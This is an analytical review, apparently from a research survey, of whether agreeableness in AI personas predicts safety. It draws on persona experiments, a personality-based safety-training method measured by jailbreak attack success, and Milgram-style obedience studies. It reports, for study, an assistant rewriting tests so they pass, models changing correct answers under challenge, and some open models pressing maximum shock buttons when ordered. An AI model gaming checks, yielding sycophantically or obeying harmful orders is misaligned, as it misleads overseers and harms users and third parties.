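Two assistants can show that a total is ambiguous. The safety direction concerns the pattern across many assistants, and it depends on which facets vary most among them. Let F₁ to F₆ be an assistant's six facet scores, and w₁ to w₆ their weights:

Agreeableness = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F₆) / 6

Safety = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + w₆F₆

The covariance of these two quantities is positive if they tend to rise together across assistants, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose first that the facets are uncorrelated, so that knowing an assistant's altruism gives no clue to its trust. Each facet then contributes only through its own variance, a measure of how widely the assistants differ on it:

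Covariance = (w₁Var(F₁) + w₂Var(F₂) + … + w₆Var(F₆)) / 6

If every facet has a variance of 1, the three kind facets contribute +3 and the two yielding facets contribute −2. The sum is +1 and the covariance is about +0.17, so the direction is positive.

If training has made all the assistants almost equally kind, so that each kind facet has a variance of only 0.1, the kind facets contribute 0.3 and the yielding facets still contribute −2. The sum is −1.7, so the direction is reversed. Each facet is as dangerous as before, but the assistants no longer differ much in kindness, so a higher total mostly means more yielding. When each yielding facet has a variance of 1, the direction reverses once the variance of each kind facet falls below two-thirds.

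Facets do correlate in people, and the table shows the results when every pair has a correlation of 0.5. The last column gives the correlation between agreeableness and safety, which is easier to compare across cases than the covariance because it always lies between −1 and +1.

| Variance of each kind facet | Correlation between facets | Sum before dividing by 6 | Covariance | Correlation of agreeableness with safety |
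|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.0 | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −1.7 | −0.28 | −0.62 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +3.5 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −2.9 | −0.49 | −0.73 |

The objection that the facets go together is partly right. When assistants differ as much in kindness as in giving way, agreeableness is a better guide to safety if these facets are correlated, but its correlation with safety is still only 0.44. When assistants are nearly equal in kindness, correlated facets make the reversal slightly stronger.

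Halving the weight on the yielding facets, to allow for the good that some deference does, still leaves the direction reversed in the second case (0.3 − 1 = −0.7). The result depends more on which facets are included. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* left out straightforwardness and modesty. Without them, two kind facets and two yielding ones remain, so the covariance would be zero if the facets had equal variances and were uncorrelated.

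The strong conclusion therefore depends on how much kindness varies among the assistants people actually use. It varies a good deal among people. In the sample Zhao and colleagues tested, the variance was 0.56 for compassion and 0.36 for politeness, so the conditions for a reversal don't seem to hold there. Commercial assistants may be more alike, because companies all train them to be helpful and considerate.

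There is little direct evidence on this. Han and colleagues found that such training raised agreeableness but did not significantly reduce how much its scores varied under repeated prompting, though it did reduce the variation in the other four Big Five traits. However, they measured agreeableness as a whole, and they tested the stability of models' answers rather than how much assistants differ in altruism or sympathy. Facet scores for a range of current assistants would be a better test.

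The calculation also suggests that different experiments could give opposite answers without contradicting each other. A comparison of cruel characters with considerate ones should tend to show a positive direction, because the two groups differ greatly in kindness. The direction could well be reversed among considerate assistants that differ mainly in how easily users can push them around.

A weight of −1 on compliance makes sense only if the questionnaire measures giving way, but Johnson's four items mostly measure the absence of hostility. A high compliance score on that scale might deserve a positive weight, which would make the case for a reversal much weaker.

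### Safety properties outside the trait

Some ways of being unsafe have little to do with agreeableness. For example, an assistant asked to repair a program might instead rewrite the program's tests so that they pass. It has cheated on the task, but it hasn't quarrelled with anyone or given in to pressure. Johnson's straightforwardness items mention cheating, but they concern exploiting other people. The HEXACO trait descriptions that Jain and colleagues reproduce list cheating and stealing under low honesty-humility, not low agreeableness.

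Carelessness is another example, since an assistant that deletes the wrong files may still be good-natured. In humans, carelessness corresponds to low conscientiousness, and Fitz and colleagues found that instructing models to be low in conscientiousness lowered their safety test scores by 20 to 40 percentage points. Even sycophancy may depend partly on other traits, given the larger effect of extraversion in *The Alignment Floor*.

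In the calculation, such properties add variation in safety that is unrelated to the agreeableness score. If this variation is as large as the variation that comes from the facets, and unrelated to it, the correlations for uncorrelated facets shrink from 0.18 to 0.13 and from −0.62 to −0.44. Their signs stay the same, but the score predicts a particular assistant's safety less well.

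## Evidence that low agreeableness makes models more harmful

Researchers have treated agreeableness as a safety measure since at least 2022. In *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) gave the Big Five Inventory to several GPT models, and later versions of the paper added GPT-4 and Llama-2-chat-7B. Their results table has an upward arrow beside agreeableness, meaning higher is better, and a downward arrow beside neuroticism. The other three traits have no arrow because the researchers considered them irrelevant to model safety.

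The reasons came from research on people. Agreeable people tend to avoid conflict and enjoy helping, and less agreeable adolescents have more hostile thoughts and behave more aggressively. The arrow marks both enjoying helping and avoiding conflict as good, although the first is a kind facet of agreeableness and the second is a yielding one.

Li and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire on the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude), narcissism (excessive self-love) and psychopathy (a lack of empathy). All scores run from 1 to 5.

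| Respondent | Agreeableness | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.30 | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 3.70 | 3.31 | 3.36 | 2.69 |
| InstructGPT | 3.87 | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.03 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4 | 4.44 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 |
| Human average | 3.78 | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 |

Psychopathy falls each time agreeableness rises, which fits the claim that low agreeableness makes models more harmful. But GPT-4 was well above the average American in agreeableness and still scored above the human average for the other two traits, manipulation and self-love. Li and colleagues suggest that the Big Five Inventory misses these traits because its statements are positively worded, and they cite earlier work in which honesty was the best predictor of both. They also suggest that agreeableness rose across the GPT series because tuning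 "makes the model more compliant". If so, part of the rise reflects greater compliance, which might make an assistant less safe.

The researchers then trained Llama-2-chat-7B on 4,318 questionnaire answers chosen for high agreeableness and low neuroticism. Its Machiavellianism score fell from 3.31 to 2.16 and its psychopathy score from 2.69 to 1.93. But they didn't test what the retrained model would do for a user, so this only shows that training on one questionnaire changes the answers to another. Later experiments measured behaviour more directly, mostly by making models disagreeable and recording what got worse.

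### Hostile personas and moral judgement

The five-model experiment by Fitz and colleagues is the most detailed of these. Their disagreeable persona described itself as extremely distrustful, immoral, dishonest, unkind, stingy, unaltruistic, uncooperative, self-important, unsympathetic, selfish and disagreeable. The agreeable persona used the opposite of each word. The researchers placed these descriptions before the questions in standard tests of general knowledge, hazardous knowledge, truthfulness, ethics and sycophancy.

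GPT-4.1 adopted the hostile role almost completely. Its self-rated psychopathy rose from 1.33 to 4.56, an increase of 81% of the scale's four-point range, and its Machiavellianism reached the maximum of 5. The agreeable prompt lowered psychopathy only to 1.11 because the default score was already close to the minimum of 1.

The table gives results for three of the tests, in per cent. The commonsense part of the ETHICS test covers everyday moral judgement. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common false beliefs. The last measure comes from their sycophancy test. The medium persona describes itself as neither agreeable nor disagreeable.

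| Test and model | Default | Highly agreeable | Medium | Highly disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commonsense ethics** | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 64.7 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.0 | 59.6 | 60.7 | 43.0 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 64.9 | 68.5 | 61.5 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 67.8 | 39.5 |
| **TruthfulQA** | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 86.2 | 80.5 |
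| Llama-3-70B | 71.5 | 71.0 | 77.2 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6 | 50.3 | 58.3 | 47.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 77.2 | 78.0 | 86.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.1 | 80.4 | 83.9 | 75.0 |
| **Answers changed when challenged** | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 79.2 | 92.8 | 37.6 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.7 | 91.5 | 73.5 | 58.1 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 62.5 | 51.1 | 31.6 | 23.9 |
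| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 26.1 | 13.2 |

With the disagreeable persona, all five models scored 20 to 32 points lower on commonsense ethics. Each question in this part of the test has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and every model scored below that. They probably still recognised the moral answer and gave the other one to fit the persona. GPT-4.1's general knowledge score fell by less than a point.

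The losses also varied by topic. GPT-4.1 lost 19 points on questions about utilitarian judgement, but less than two points each on duty, justice and virtue.

These results are clear evidence that a hostile persona can worsen a model's moral answers. They are weaker evidence about agreeableness itself, because the prompt contained the words "immoral" and "dishonest". A model that obeys an instruction to be extremely immoral will get moral questions wrong whatever its agreeableness. The prompt also affected other traits, lowering GPT-4.1's self-rated conscientiousness from 4.05 to 2.68 even though it didn't mention carelessness.

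Fitz and colleagues also tested a persona that combined low agreeableness with low conscientiousness and high neuroticism. It lowered GPT-4.1's commonsense score by 26.4 points. This drop can't be attributed to low agreeableness alone, since low conscientiousness on its own lowered the score by 32.7 points. But low agreeableness on its own lowered it by 30.1 points, and in all five models scores fell further with it than with the combination. The difference was large in DeepSeek-V3, where the disagreeable persona scored 39.5% and the combined one 62.8%.

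Low agreeableness had the opposite effect on the sycophancy test. Disagreeable personas changed their answers less often than the default in every model. In Llama-3-70B the rate fell from 79.2% to 6.4%, even though the same prompt made that model worse at ethics. A lower rate isn't always better, because the measure doesn't separate abandoning a correct answer from fixing a wrong one. The disagreeable Llama-3-8B got only 39.4% of its first answers right, so it was often standing by a mistake.

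An assistant can be callous and still back down. The hostile combined persona in GPT-4.1 changed 81.9% of its answers, and a persona that was only low in conscientiousness changed 98.8%.

### Why the advice is to aim for the middle

The table also helps explain why Fitz and colleagues recommend medium agreeableness. In all five models, the medium persona had the best TruthfulQA score and changed its answers less often than the default. But it did worse than the default on commonsense ethics in four of them.

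Agreeableness probably did not produce the gains, though. Fitz and colleagues also wrote medium prompts for each of the other four traits, and all of them raised TruthfulQA scores in every model. The medium conscientiousness prompt gave GPT-4.1 its highest score, 88.4%. After the medium agreeableness prompt, GPT-4.1, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 each rated themselves exactly 3.00 on all five traits. The instruction to be neither kind nor unkind seems to have made their whole personality neutral, which may have led them to answer factual questions more soberly. The advice may still be good, but these results can't show that an assistant with moderate agreeableness and an otherwise normal personality would be safer.

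The tests also don't measure harmful compliance, because none of them includes a user asking for help with something harmful, like the landlord who wants to open his tenant's door. The hazardous knowledge test measures what a model knows about dangerous subjects, but a model that knows a lot may still refuse to share it.

### Bias and abusive language

*Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a cleaner description of low agreeableness, based on the HEXACO model, which puts honesty in a separate dimension. The disagreeable persona holds grudges, criticises others' shortcomings, defends its views stubbornly and angers readily. The agreeable persona forgives, judges leniently, compromises and keeps its temper. Neither description mentions morality or honesty.

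The researchers gave these personas to three models and first measured bias with 29,246 questions that don't give enough information to answer them. A question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which is forgetful. The correct answer is always that nobody can tell. A score of 0 means no overall bias, and 100 means every answer follows the stereotype.

They also had the models continue 1,199 sentence openings likely to draw out abusive language. An automatic classifier rated how likely each continuation was to be toxic, from 0 to 100.

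| Model | Bias: default | Bias: agreeable | Bias: disagreeable | Toxicity: default | Toxicity: agreeable | Toxicity: disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.55 | 0.54 | 3.39 | 13.2 | 6.4 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.50 | 1.54 | 6.41 | 21.2 | 9.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.07 | −0.36 | 1.85 | 26.1 | 10.6 | 36.7 |

The disagreeable persona was more biased in all three models, although bias scores stayed low. The effect on toxicity was much larger. Given an opening about anyone who "calls me out", GPT-4o-mini's agreeable persona called such a person an opportunity for growth, and its continuation scored 0.74 for toxicity. The disagreeable persona called them an absolute fool, and its continuation scored 61.2.

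Toxicity fell by more than half in each model when the persona was more agreeable than the default, whereas the ethics scores in the previous experiment did not improve. This is the best evidence in these studies that raising agreeableness does some good, not just that lowering it does harm.

Much of the drop in toxicity could come from giving the model almost any positive character, not from agreeableness in particular. Wang and colleagues wrote six personas, each high in one HEXACO trait, and all six were less toxic than the default in every model. Averaged across the models, the agreeable persona had the lowest toxicity score, at 8.7, compared with 11.6 for the extraverted persona and 20.2 for the default.

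The other is that the classifier doesn't distinguish warmth from flattery. A persona low in honesty-humility, described as flattering others to get what it wants, was also less toxic than the default in all three models. It continued the sentence above by calling the critic an absolute genius. Wang and colleagues warn against using this persona to reduce toxicity, because insincere agreement could erode users' trust and lead them into bad decisions. A model can score low on toxicity and still show the kind of sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

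### Training a model to reject hostile statements

A persona given in a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt, so a change in the model itself would be stronger evidence. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) cites *Bullying the Machine* (Xu, Sanghi and Kankanhalli, 2025) as showing that assigning negative traits to models makes them more likely to be harmful. Merzouk and colleagues take the opposite approach with their own method, Latent Personality Alignment. They train a model to reject descriptions of bad character, then test whether it also refuses harmful requests.

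The main version has four steps:

1. The researchers choose 66 questionnaire statements describing someone low in agreeableness, conscientiousness or emotional stability. Typical examples are "I insult people", "I shirk my duties" and "I get upset easily". The correct response to each is "I do not agree with this statement."
2. They show the model a statement, with instructions that present the task as a personality self-assessment. They then search for a limited change to the model's internal activations, the numbers that represent the text inside the network, that pushes it towards agreeing.
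3. With that change in place, they adjust the model until it disagrees anyway.
4. They repeat the search and the adjustment. The open model Qwen3-8B needed 30 rounds, which took minutes on a single graphics processor.

A statement x produces activations f(x), and the search finds a change δ, no larger than a fixed size, that pushes the model towards agreeing with x. The model must learn to disagree when it works from f(x) + δ. Ordinary training would only require it to disagree given f(x), which it could do through a superficial habit. The hope is that the internal features behind a hostile or careless self-description overlap with those the model uses when it answers a harmful request, so that training it to resist the self-description also makes it resist answering the request.

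The training statements never mention dangerous requests, but training on them made attacks much less successful. In Qwen3-8B, attack success fell to nearly zero for plain harmful requests and for five kinds of disguised ones, with little loss on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and truthfulness. The conventional version of this training used 4,947 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and another 165,297 harmless prompts to preserve the model's abilities. The personality version also greatly reduced attack success in Llama-3-8B, though the conventional version did better on plain requests. In Mistral-7B, which had much less safety training, attack success on plain requests fell from 79% to 33% after only eight rounds.

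The self-assessment instructions included a sentence allowing the model to refuse a question, which could have taught it to refuse in general. To check this, Merzouk and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B without that sentence, and attack success on plain requests was still only 4%.

The training made the model somewhat more likely to refuse harmless prompts that look dangerous, but not enough to explain the fall in attack success. On 1,000 such prompts, the refusal rate rose from 53% to 66%, compared with 99% for the conventional method.

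### Which part of the training did the work?

The result is the strongest sign so far that character and harmful compliance are connected inside a model. It is weaker evidence about agreeableness, because Merzouk and colleagues report no version trained on agreeableness alone. They print the statements for a variant that mixes desirable and undesirable descriptions, and call the undesirable ones representative of the main training set. Of those 38 undesirable statements, 15 concern agreeableness, 10 conscientiousness and 13 emotional stability. Rejecting "I shirk my duties" might matter as much as rejecting "I insult people", especially since careless personas did so badly in the experiment by Fitz and colleagues.

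The main version also trains the model only to reject undesirable statements. The model learns to deny that it is indifferent to other people's feelings, but not to say that it loves to help them. Merzouk and colleagues also tried adding desirable statements and using only desirable ones. These variants matched the main version on attack success but lost more general ability. When the researchers compared variants at the point where attack success reached 5%, the main version scored at least 19% higher than any other on a short test of general knowledge. They suggest that training a model to endorse a good trait interferes with more of what it knows than training it to reject a bad one, but they haven't tested this explanation.

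Reversing the labels produced the result that is hardest to explain by the model's character. The model learned to agree that it insults people and to deny that it loves to help. Its attack success eventually fell too, but its abilities also declined severely. The same happened when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, and when they used statements about art, intellect and sociability.

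The training probably damaged the model until it could no longer produce a harmful answer that worked. A nastier self-description is unlikely to have made it more principled. Useless answers and refusals both count as failed attacks, so low attack success alone doesn't prove that the model learned good character. However, the relevant statements and correct labels produced low attack success in a model that still worked, which damage alone can't explain.

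The training might even encourage the model to yield somewhat in arguments, because the model must learn to deny the statement "I contradict others", which is on the printed list of undesirable statements. Merzouk and colleagues didn't test sycophancy, so we don't know whether their safer models were also more likely to yield.

### Is kindness safe, or is hostility unsafe?

The two claims lead to different predictions about an ordinary assistant, which already scores around 4 for agreeableness. If kindness is protective, making the assistant more agreeable should make it safer. If hostility is the problem, raising agreeableness should help little once the hostility is gone.

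Comparing the raw results of Fitz and colleagues is unfair to kindness, because most of their models had far more room to fall in agreeableness than to rise. Dividing the change in commonsense ethics by the change in agreeableness allows for this:

| Model | Rise in agreeableness | Ethics gain per point of rise | Fall in agreeableness | Ethics loss per point of fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 1.3 | 3.13 | 9.6 |
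| Llama-3-70B | 0.82 | 2.0 | 2.82 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | −4.5 | 2.56 | 7.8 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.85 | 4.2 | 3.03 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.55 | 1.0 | 1.94 | 16.5 |

The losses are larger than the gains in every model, and in Llama-3-8B the agreeable persona did worse than the default. DeepSeek-V3 is the most informative case because it started near the middle of the scale and had the most room to improve, yet its ethics score rose by only 1.6 points when its agreeableness rose by about a point and a half. The calculation is rough, since a point near the top of a questionnaire may not mean the same as a point near the bottom, but the pattern is consistent. At least three quarters of each model's loss came between the medium persona and the hostile one, so moving from agreeable to neutral did comparatively little harm.

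The exception is abusive language, where the agreeable personas of Wang and colleagues clearly improved on the default. But HEXACO agreeableness is largely patience and a lack of anger, so this improvement, too, may come from removing hostility that the default still showed when provoked. The training method of Merzouk and colleagues also worked best when it taught a model what not to be.

The evidence gives good support to the claim that hostile models are unsafe, but only weak support to the claim that kind models are safe. It covers no models newer than spring 2025, and the link to harmful compliance rests mainly on three small models. Other experiments test the effects of kindness more directly, including those in which agreeable personas refuse harmful orders and those that use warmth fine-tuning, which trains a model further to give friendlier and more empathetic replies. For now, a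 very low agreeableness score is a good reason to worry about an assistant, but a rise from 4 to 5 is a much weaker reason for reassurance. When GPT-4.1's score rose by that amount, it gained one point on commonsense ethics, but the share of answers it changed under pressure also rose from 9.5% to 16%.

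## Obedience to harmful orders in people and in model personas

An agreeable person ordered to hurt someone may refuse out of sympathy for the victim or obey to avoid confrontation. Psychologists have studied how people respond to such orders since the early 1960s. Researchers have since turned the best-known experiment into a story that language models continue, with an agreeable or disagreeable character in the main role. The results conflict, because more agreeable people gave somewhat stronger electric shocks, while more agreeable characters stopped much sooner.

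### Milgram's procedure

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, told 40 men that they were helping with a study of memory. Each man played the teacher, and an accomplice played the learner in a separate room. After each wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next in a row of 30 switches, which seemed to give the learner electric shocks rising from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but at around 315 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter urged him on with up to four scripted prods, such as "The experiment requires that you continue." The session ended if he still refused after the fourth.

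In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) reported that 26 of the 40 men gave the last shock. He had suspected that obedience might be "a prepotent impulse overriding training in ethics, sympathy, and moral conduct" (quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, 2026). Psychiatrists who read a description of the study expected almost nobody to go that far. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) points out that the rate in one later version was 62.5%, about 500 times their estimate.

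Milgram ran 23 versions in all, and obedience varied enormously between them. These are some of the counts that Haslam and colleagues collected:

| Version | Teachers who gave the last shock |
|---|---|
| Learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
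| Experimenter leaves and tells the teacher to carry on | 9 of 40 |
| Someone else presses the switches | 37 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

When the men acting as teachers chose the shock level themselves, all but one stopped short of the maximum, so a wish to hurt the learner can't explain the other results. Teachers obeyed less when the learner was closer to them or when the experimenter was further away.

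One explanation is that people dread confronting the experimenter in person. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, cite an analysis of Milgram's versions that supports it. On average, 55% of teachers went to the end when they could stop only by clashing with the experimenter, compared with 11% when they could stop without a clash. The NEO facet of compliance describes a tendency to avoid clashes, so it seems to contribute to obedience here. But the figures compare situations, so they don't show that people who score high on compliance find it harder to walk out.

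The men who reached 450 volts may not have been the most deferential. In *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, Robbins describes how David Kaposi and David Sumeghy re-coded recordings of 136 sessions to check whether teachers followed the whole procedure, including the parts that were supposed to make it a learning experiment. The people who kept giving shocks had stopped following the whole procedure. Someone who simply did as he was told would presumably have followed all the instructions.

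### A game show and a telephone survey

Milgram believed that obedience had some basis in personality but admitted he hadn't found it. The most direct evidence on agreeableness comes from Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*. They expected agreeable people to obey more, because such people avoid upsetting others and go along with social expectations.

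The participants were adults from the Paris area who had earlier taken part in a fake television game show. Each received €40 and believed they were helping to film a pilot. The participant asked 27 questions, and an accomplice posing as the other player got 24 wrong. Each mistake brought a shock 20 volts stronger than the last, up to 460 volts. The accomplice's recorded voice grunted from 80 volts, later cried out in pain and refused to go on, then begged for the game to stop, and went silent after 420 volts.

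A national television weather forecaster hosted the show and used five prods. Four resembled Milgram's, and the fifth was "you can't make him lose; what will the audience think?" In the standard version, 81% of participants went to the end. When the host walked off at 80 volts and left the players to continue alone, 28% went to the end, although only seven people played that version.

About eight months later, interviewers telephoned the participants from the other versions for what seemed to be an unrelated opinion poll. The 66 who took part, 35 men and 31 women, described their own personalities. The researchers compared each person's agreeableness with the strongest shock that person had given. These shocks averaged 402 volts.

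Agreeableness correlated with shock intensity at 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.47), and conscientiousness at 0.34 (0.11 to 0.54). Extraversion, openness and neuroticism showed no clear relationship with the shocks. People who placed themselves further to the left politically gave weaker shocks.

Another analysis used all five traits together to predict how many volts short of the maximum each person would stop. The coefficient for agreeableness was −0.99, which means a person one point higher in agreeableness would be expected to stop only e^−0.99, or about 37%, as far short (for example, 37 volts below the maximum instead of 100). But the confidence interval on that 37% runs from 15% to 90%, so the effect could be large or slight.

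This is weak support for a claim about agreeable people in general. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in how participants ranked, and its interval nearly reaches zero. The questionnaire listed 40 adjectives covering all five traits and gave no facet scores, so we can't tell whether the people who gave the strongest shocks were unusually reluctant to argue, trusting or kind.

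Another problem is that participants completed the personality questionnaire after the shocks, and taking part might have changed how they saw themselves. Bègue and colleagues think this probably had little effect, since traits are fairly stable and eight months had passed. That is reasonable, but giving the questionnaire beforehand would have avoided the problem.

An agreeable participant could also have told herself that she was continuing for the contestant's sake, though his screams must have made that hard to believe. The two players were a team and won by getting through all 27 questions. The host's last prod appealed to the contestant's chances of winning as well as to the audience.

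### Other evidence from people

The link did not appear in a study of 39 psychology undergraduates who filled in personality questionnaires and then took part in a 15-step version of Milgram's experiment. Obedience had no meaningful association with any of the Big Five traits, or with Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy. However, the students varied little in whether they obeyed, which left little for any trait to explain. And with only 39 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be statistically significant, so a study this size would usually miss a true correlation of 0.26.

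A finer measure combined how many prods each student needed with when the first one came. Agreeableness made no difference on this measure either. More conscientious students were more reluctant to continue, the opposite of what the French data would suggest.

When so few people refuse to obey, even a real effect of personality is hard to detect. Grzyb and Dolinski recently ran a shortened version of Milgram's experiment in Poland, stopping at the tenth switch, 150 volts, for ethical reasons. In the usual set-up, only 4 of 40 people refused to go that far. When participants had first taught the learner the material, 9 of 40 refused. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the people who had taught him also needed more prods. They may have hesitated because they felt responsible for him. Grzyb and Dolinski's list of traits studied in this setting gives only one reference for agreeableness.

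Research on conformity is a little more extensive. It usually follows Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give plainly wrong answers. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 210 people, each grouped with five accomplices. Participants followed the group's wrong answer in 33% of cases, and in 25% when correct answers earned money. Of the Big Five personality traits, only openness had a convincing relationship with conformity.

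An experiment by Kosloff and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader also describe, did find that students high in agreeableness and conscientiousness and low in neuroticism conformed more when rating how funny some unfunny cartoons were. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) reports that this combination of traits, called stability, went with conformity face to face but not online. That fits the idea that agreeable people conform to avoid awkwardness in person. It is less clear what this would imply for a chatbot, which never meets users face to face.

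Agreeable people may also be easier to persuade. Bègue and colleagues cite unpublished work in which persuasive messages influenced agreeable people more than other people, whether the arguments were good or bad. Another study they cite found a correlation of 0.20 between agreeableness and valuing conformity. When owners and trainers rated 100 horses, the trait most like agreeableness included obedience.

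Going along with a group's opinion of a cartoon is very different from hurting someone, however. Capuano and Chekroun's review includes an online discussion of torture in which people with strong moral convictions resisted the majority, both publicly and privately. Bègue and colleagues report that when researchers gave people an unethical request and a chance to report it, those who obeyed couldn't be distinguished from those who didn't by standard personality measures. The human evidence therefore gives some reason to expect agreeable people to yield on small matters, but only one modest result connects agreeableness to severe harm.

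### The same story with a model as the teacher

*Assessing Social Alignment*, which its researchers revised in August 2025, adapted a method from *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022). Instead of putting a model in front of a shock generator, they had it continue a story about a Milgram session:

1. An introduction sets the scene and lists the personality traits of a character called The Teacher.
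2. A fixed passage gives the current voltage and the learner's latest answer.
3. The model writes what The Teacher does next.
4. The model then judges whether The Teacher has ended the experiment. If so, the story stops.
5. If The Teacher only hesitated, the experimenter demands that the experiment continue. More than five failed demands at one level also end the story.

The researchers ran the story 50 times for each personality. The table shows the average level at which The Teacher stopped.

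| Model | Least agreeable | No traits given | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 |

These levels can't correspond directly to Milgram's 30 switches, because some of the averages are above 35. The levels may also include stages at which the learner answers correctly. This doesn't affect the comparison between characters, which has the same direction in every model.

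The result was clearest in GPT-4o, where every one of the most agreeable teachers stopped before the learner started pounding on the wall. They also refused more often per level, about six times per run over five or six levels, compared with about 13 times over 29 levels for teachers with no assigned traits. The most agreeable teachers were less consistent in the other two models, with a standard deviation of about 13 levels in both, compared with 3 in GPT-4o, so some of them must have continued for many levels.

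Rewording the introduction barely changed the pattern in GPT-4o. Over 20 runs per character, the averages were 35.3 for the least agreeable teacher, 26.8 with no traits and 7.1 for the most agreeable. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was less violent overall than the May 2024 version and responded more strongly to the agreeable description. Both versions have the same name, so later training rather than the base model probably produced some of the effect.

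The stories are stronger evidence than the ethics tests by Fitz and colleagues that kindness protects people. In the ethics tests, hostile personas did much worse than the default and agreeable ones did hardly any better. In the stories, making the teacher agreeable lowered the stopping level by 9 to 24 levels, while making the teacher disagreeable raised it by less than 5. But the disagreeable teachers had little room to do worse, since the ordinary ones already went most of the way up the scale. The contrast between the two experiments may be due more to where each scale ends than to kindness and hostility.

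Conscientiousness didn't follow the human pattern either. GPT-4o's least and most conscientious teachers stopped at 28.5 and 29.2, about the same as a teacher with no traits.

### Why the agreeable teacher refuses

The text the models wrote supports the researchers' suggestion that agreeableness was a proxy for goodness. The most agreeable teachers often worried about the learner, felt remorse and apologised for the shocks. A model trained on a great deal of fiction would have learned that a good person in a story about torture stops it.

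The description may have given the models the same hint. The adjectives come from earlier work on shaping models' personalities, which Fitz and Romero co-authored. Their later experiment described the disagreeable persona as "immoral" and "dishonest" and the agreeable one as the opposite. If the teachers had similar descriptions, the obedience experiment partly tested whether a character described as extremely moral would refuse to electrocute someone. The agreeable persona that Wang and colleagues used would make a fairer test, since its description leaves out morality and includes a readiness to compromise that the experimenter could exploit.

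It also matters that the model was writing about somebody else. The researchers chose the third person to get the model's prediction of how a teacher with a given personality would behave, and people are bad at predicting what Milgram's teachers will do. *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm* explains that they think about how evil someone would have to be to give the last shock and overlook the pressure of the situation. A model that has learned from human writing could easily make the same mistake once the prompt draws attention to personality. With no traits in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 wrote teachers who behaved much like Milgram's.

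The choice of models reinforces this doubt. The researchers dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it kept apologising and saying it couldn't pretend. They also counted a few safety refusals from GPT-4o: nine with no traits in the prompt, five for the least agreeable teacher and one for the most agreeable. Such replies arguably come from the assistant rather than The Teacher, so dropping a model for giving them removes evidence about how an assistant would behave.

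The agreeable teachers were kind to the learner, whereas agreeable guests on a French game show may have been trying to please the host.

These explanations are compatible, and the data can't separate them. A first-person version with a friendly experimenter and a barely visible learner would help distinguish them. If the agreeable character still refused, its kindness would be a more likely explanation.

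### Newer models as the teacher

Most obedience experiments on newer models put the model itself, rather than a character, in the role of teacher. They don't vary agreeableness, so they can't confirm or refute the pattern in the stories, but they do show that the results depend heavily on the set-up.

In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) tested 11 open models on 12 shock buttons. At each step, the model had to reply either that it had pressed the button or that it refused, and it could add a comment. A scripted experimenter had five prods to use over the whole session. In the version closest to Milgram's, LiquidAI's LFM2-24B pressed the last button in 28 of 30 trials, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B in 20 and Google's Gemma 3n in 15. The other eight models each pressed it at most once.

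DeepSeek-V3 was tested both as a narrator of these stories and as the teacher, so the two roles can be roughly compared. When it narrated with no personality instructions, its teachers rarely stopped before the learner pounded on the wall at 315 volts, though many stopped soon afterwards. When it was the teacher, it never pressed the last button in 30 trials and stopped on average between the seventh and eighth buttons. The prods and scales differ, and the two teams may have used different releases of the model, so these results can't show whether a model would do what it writes for a character.

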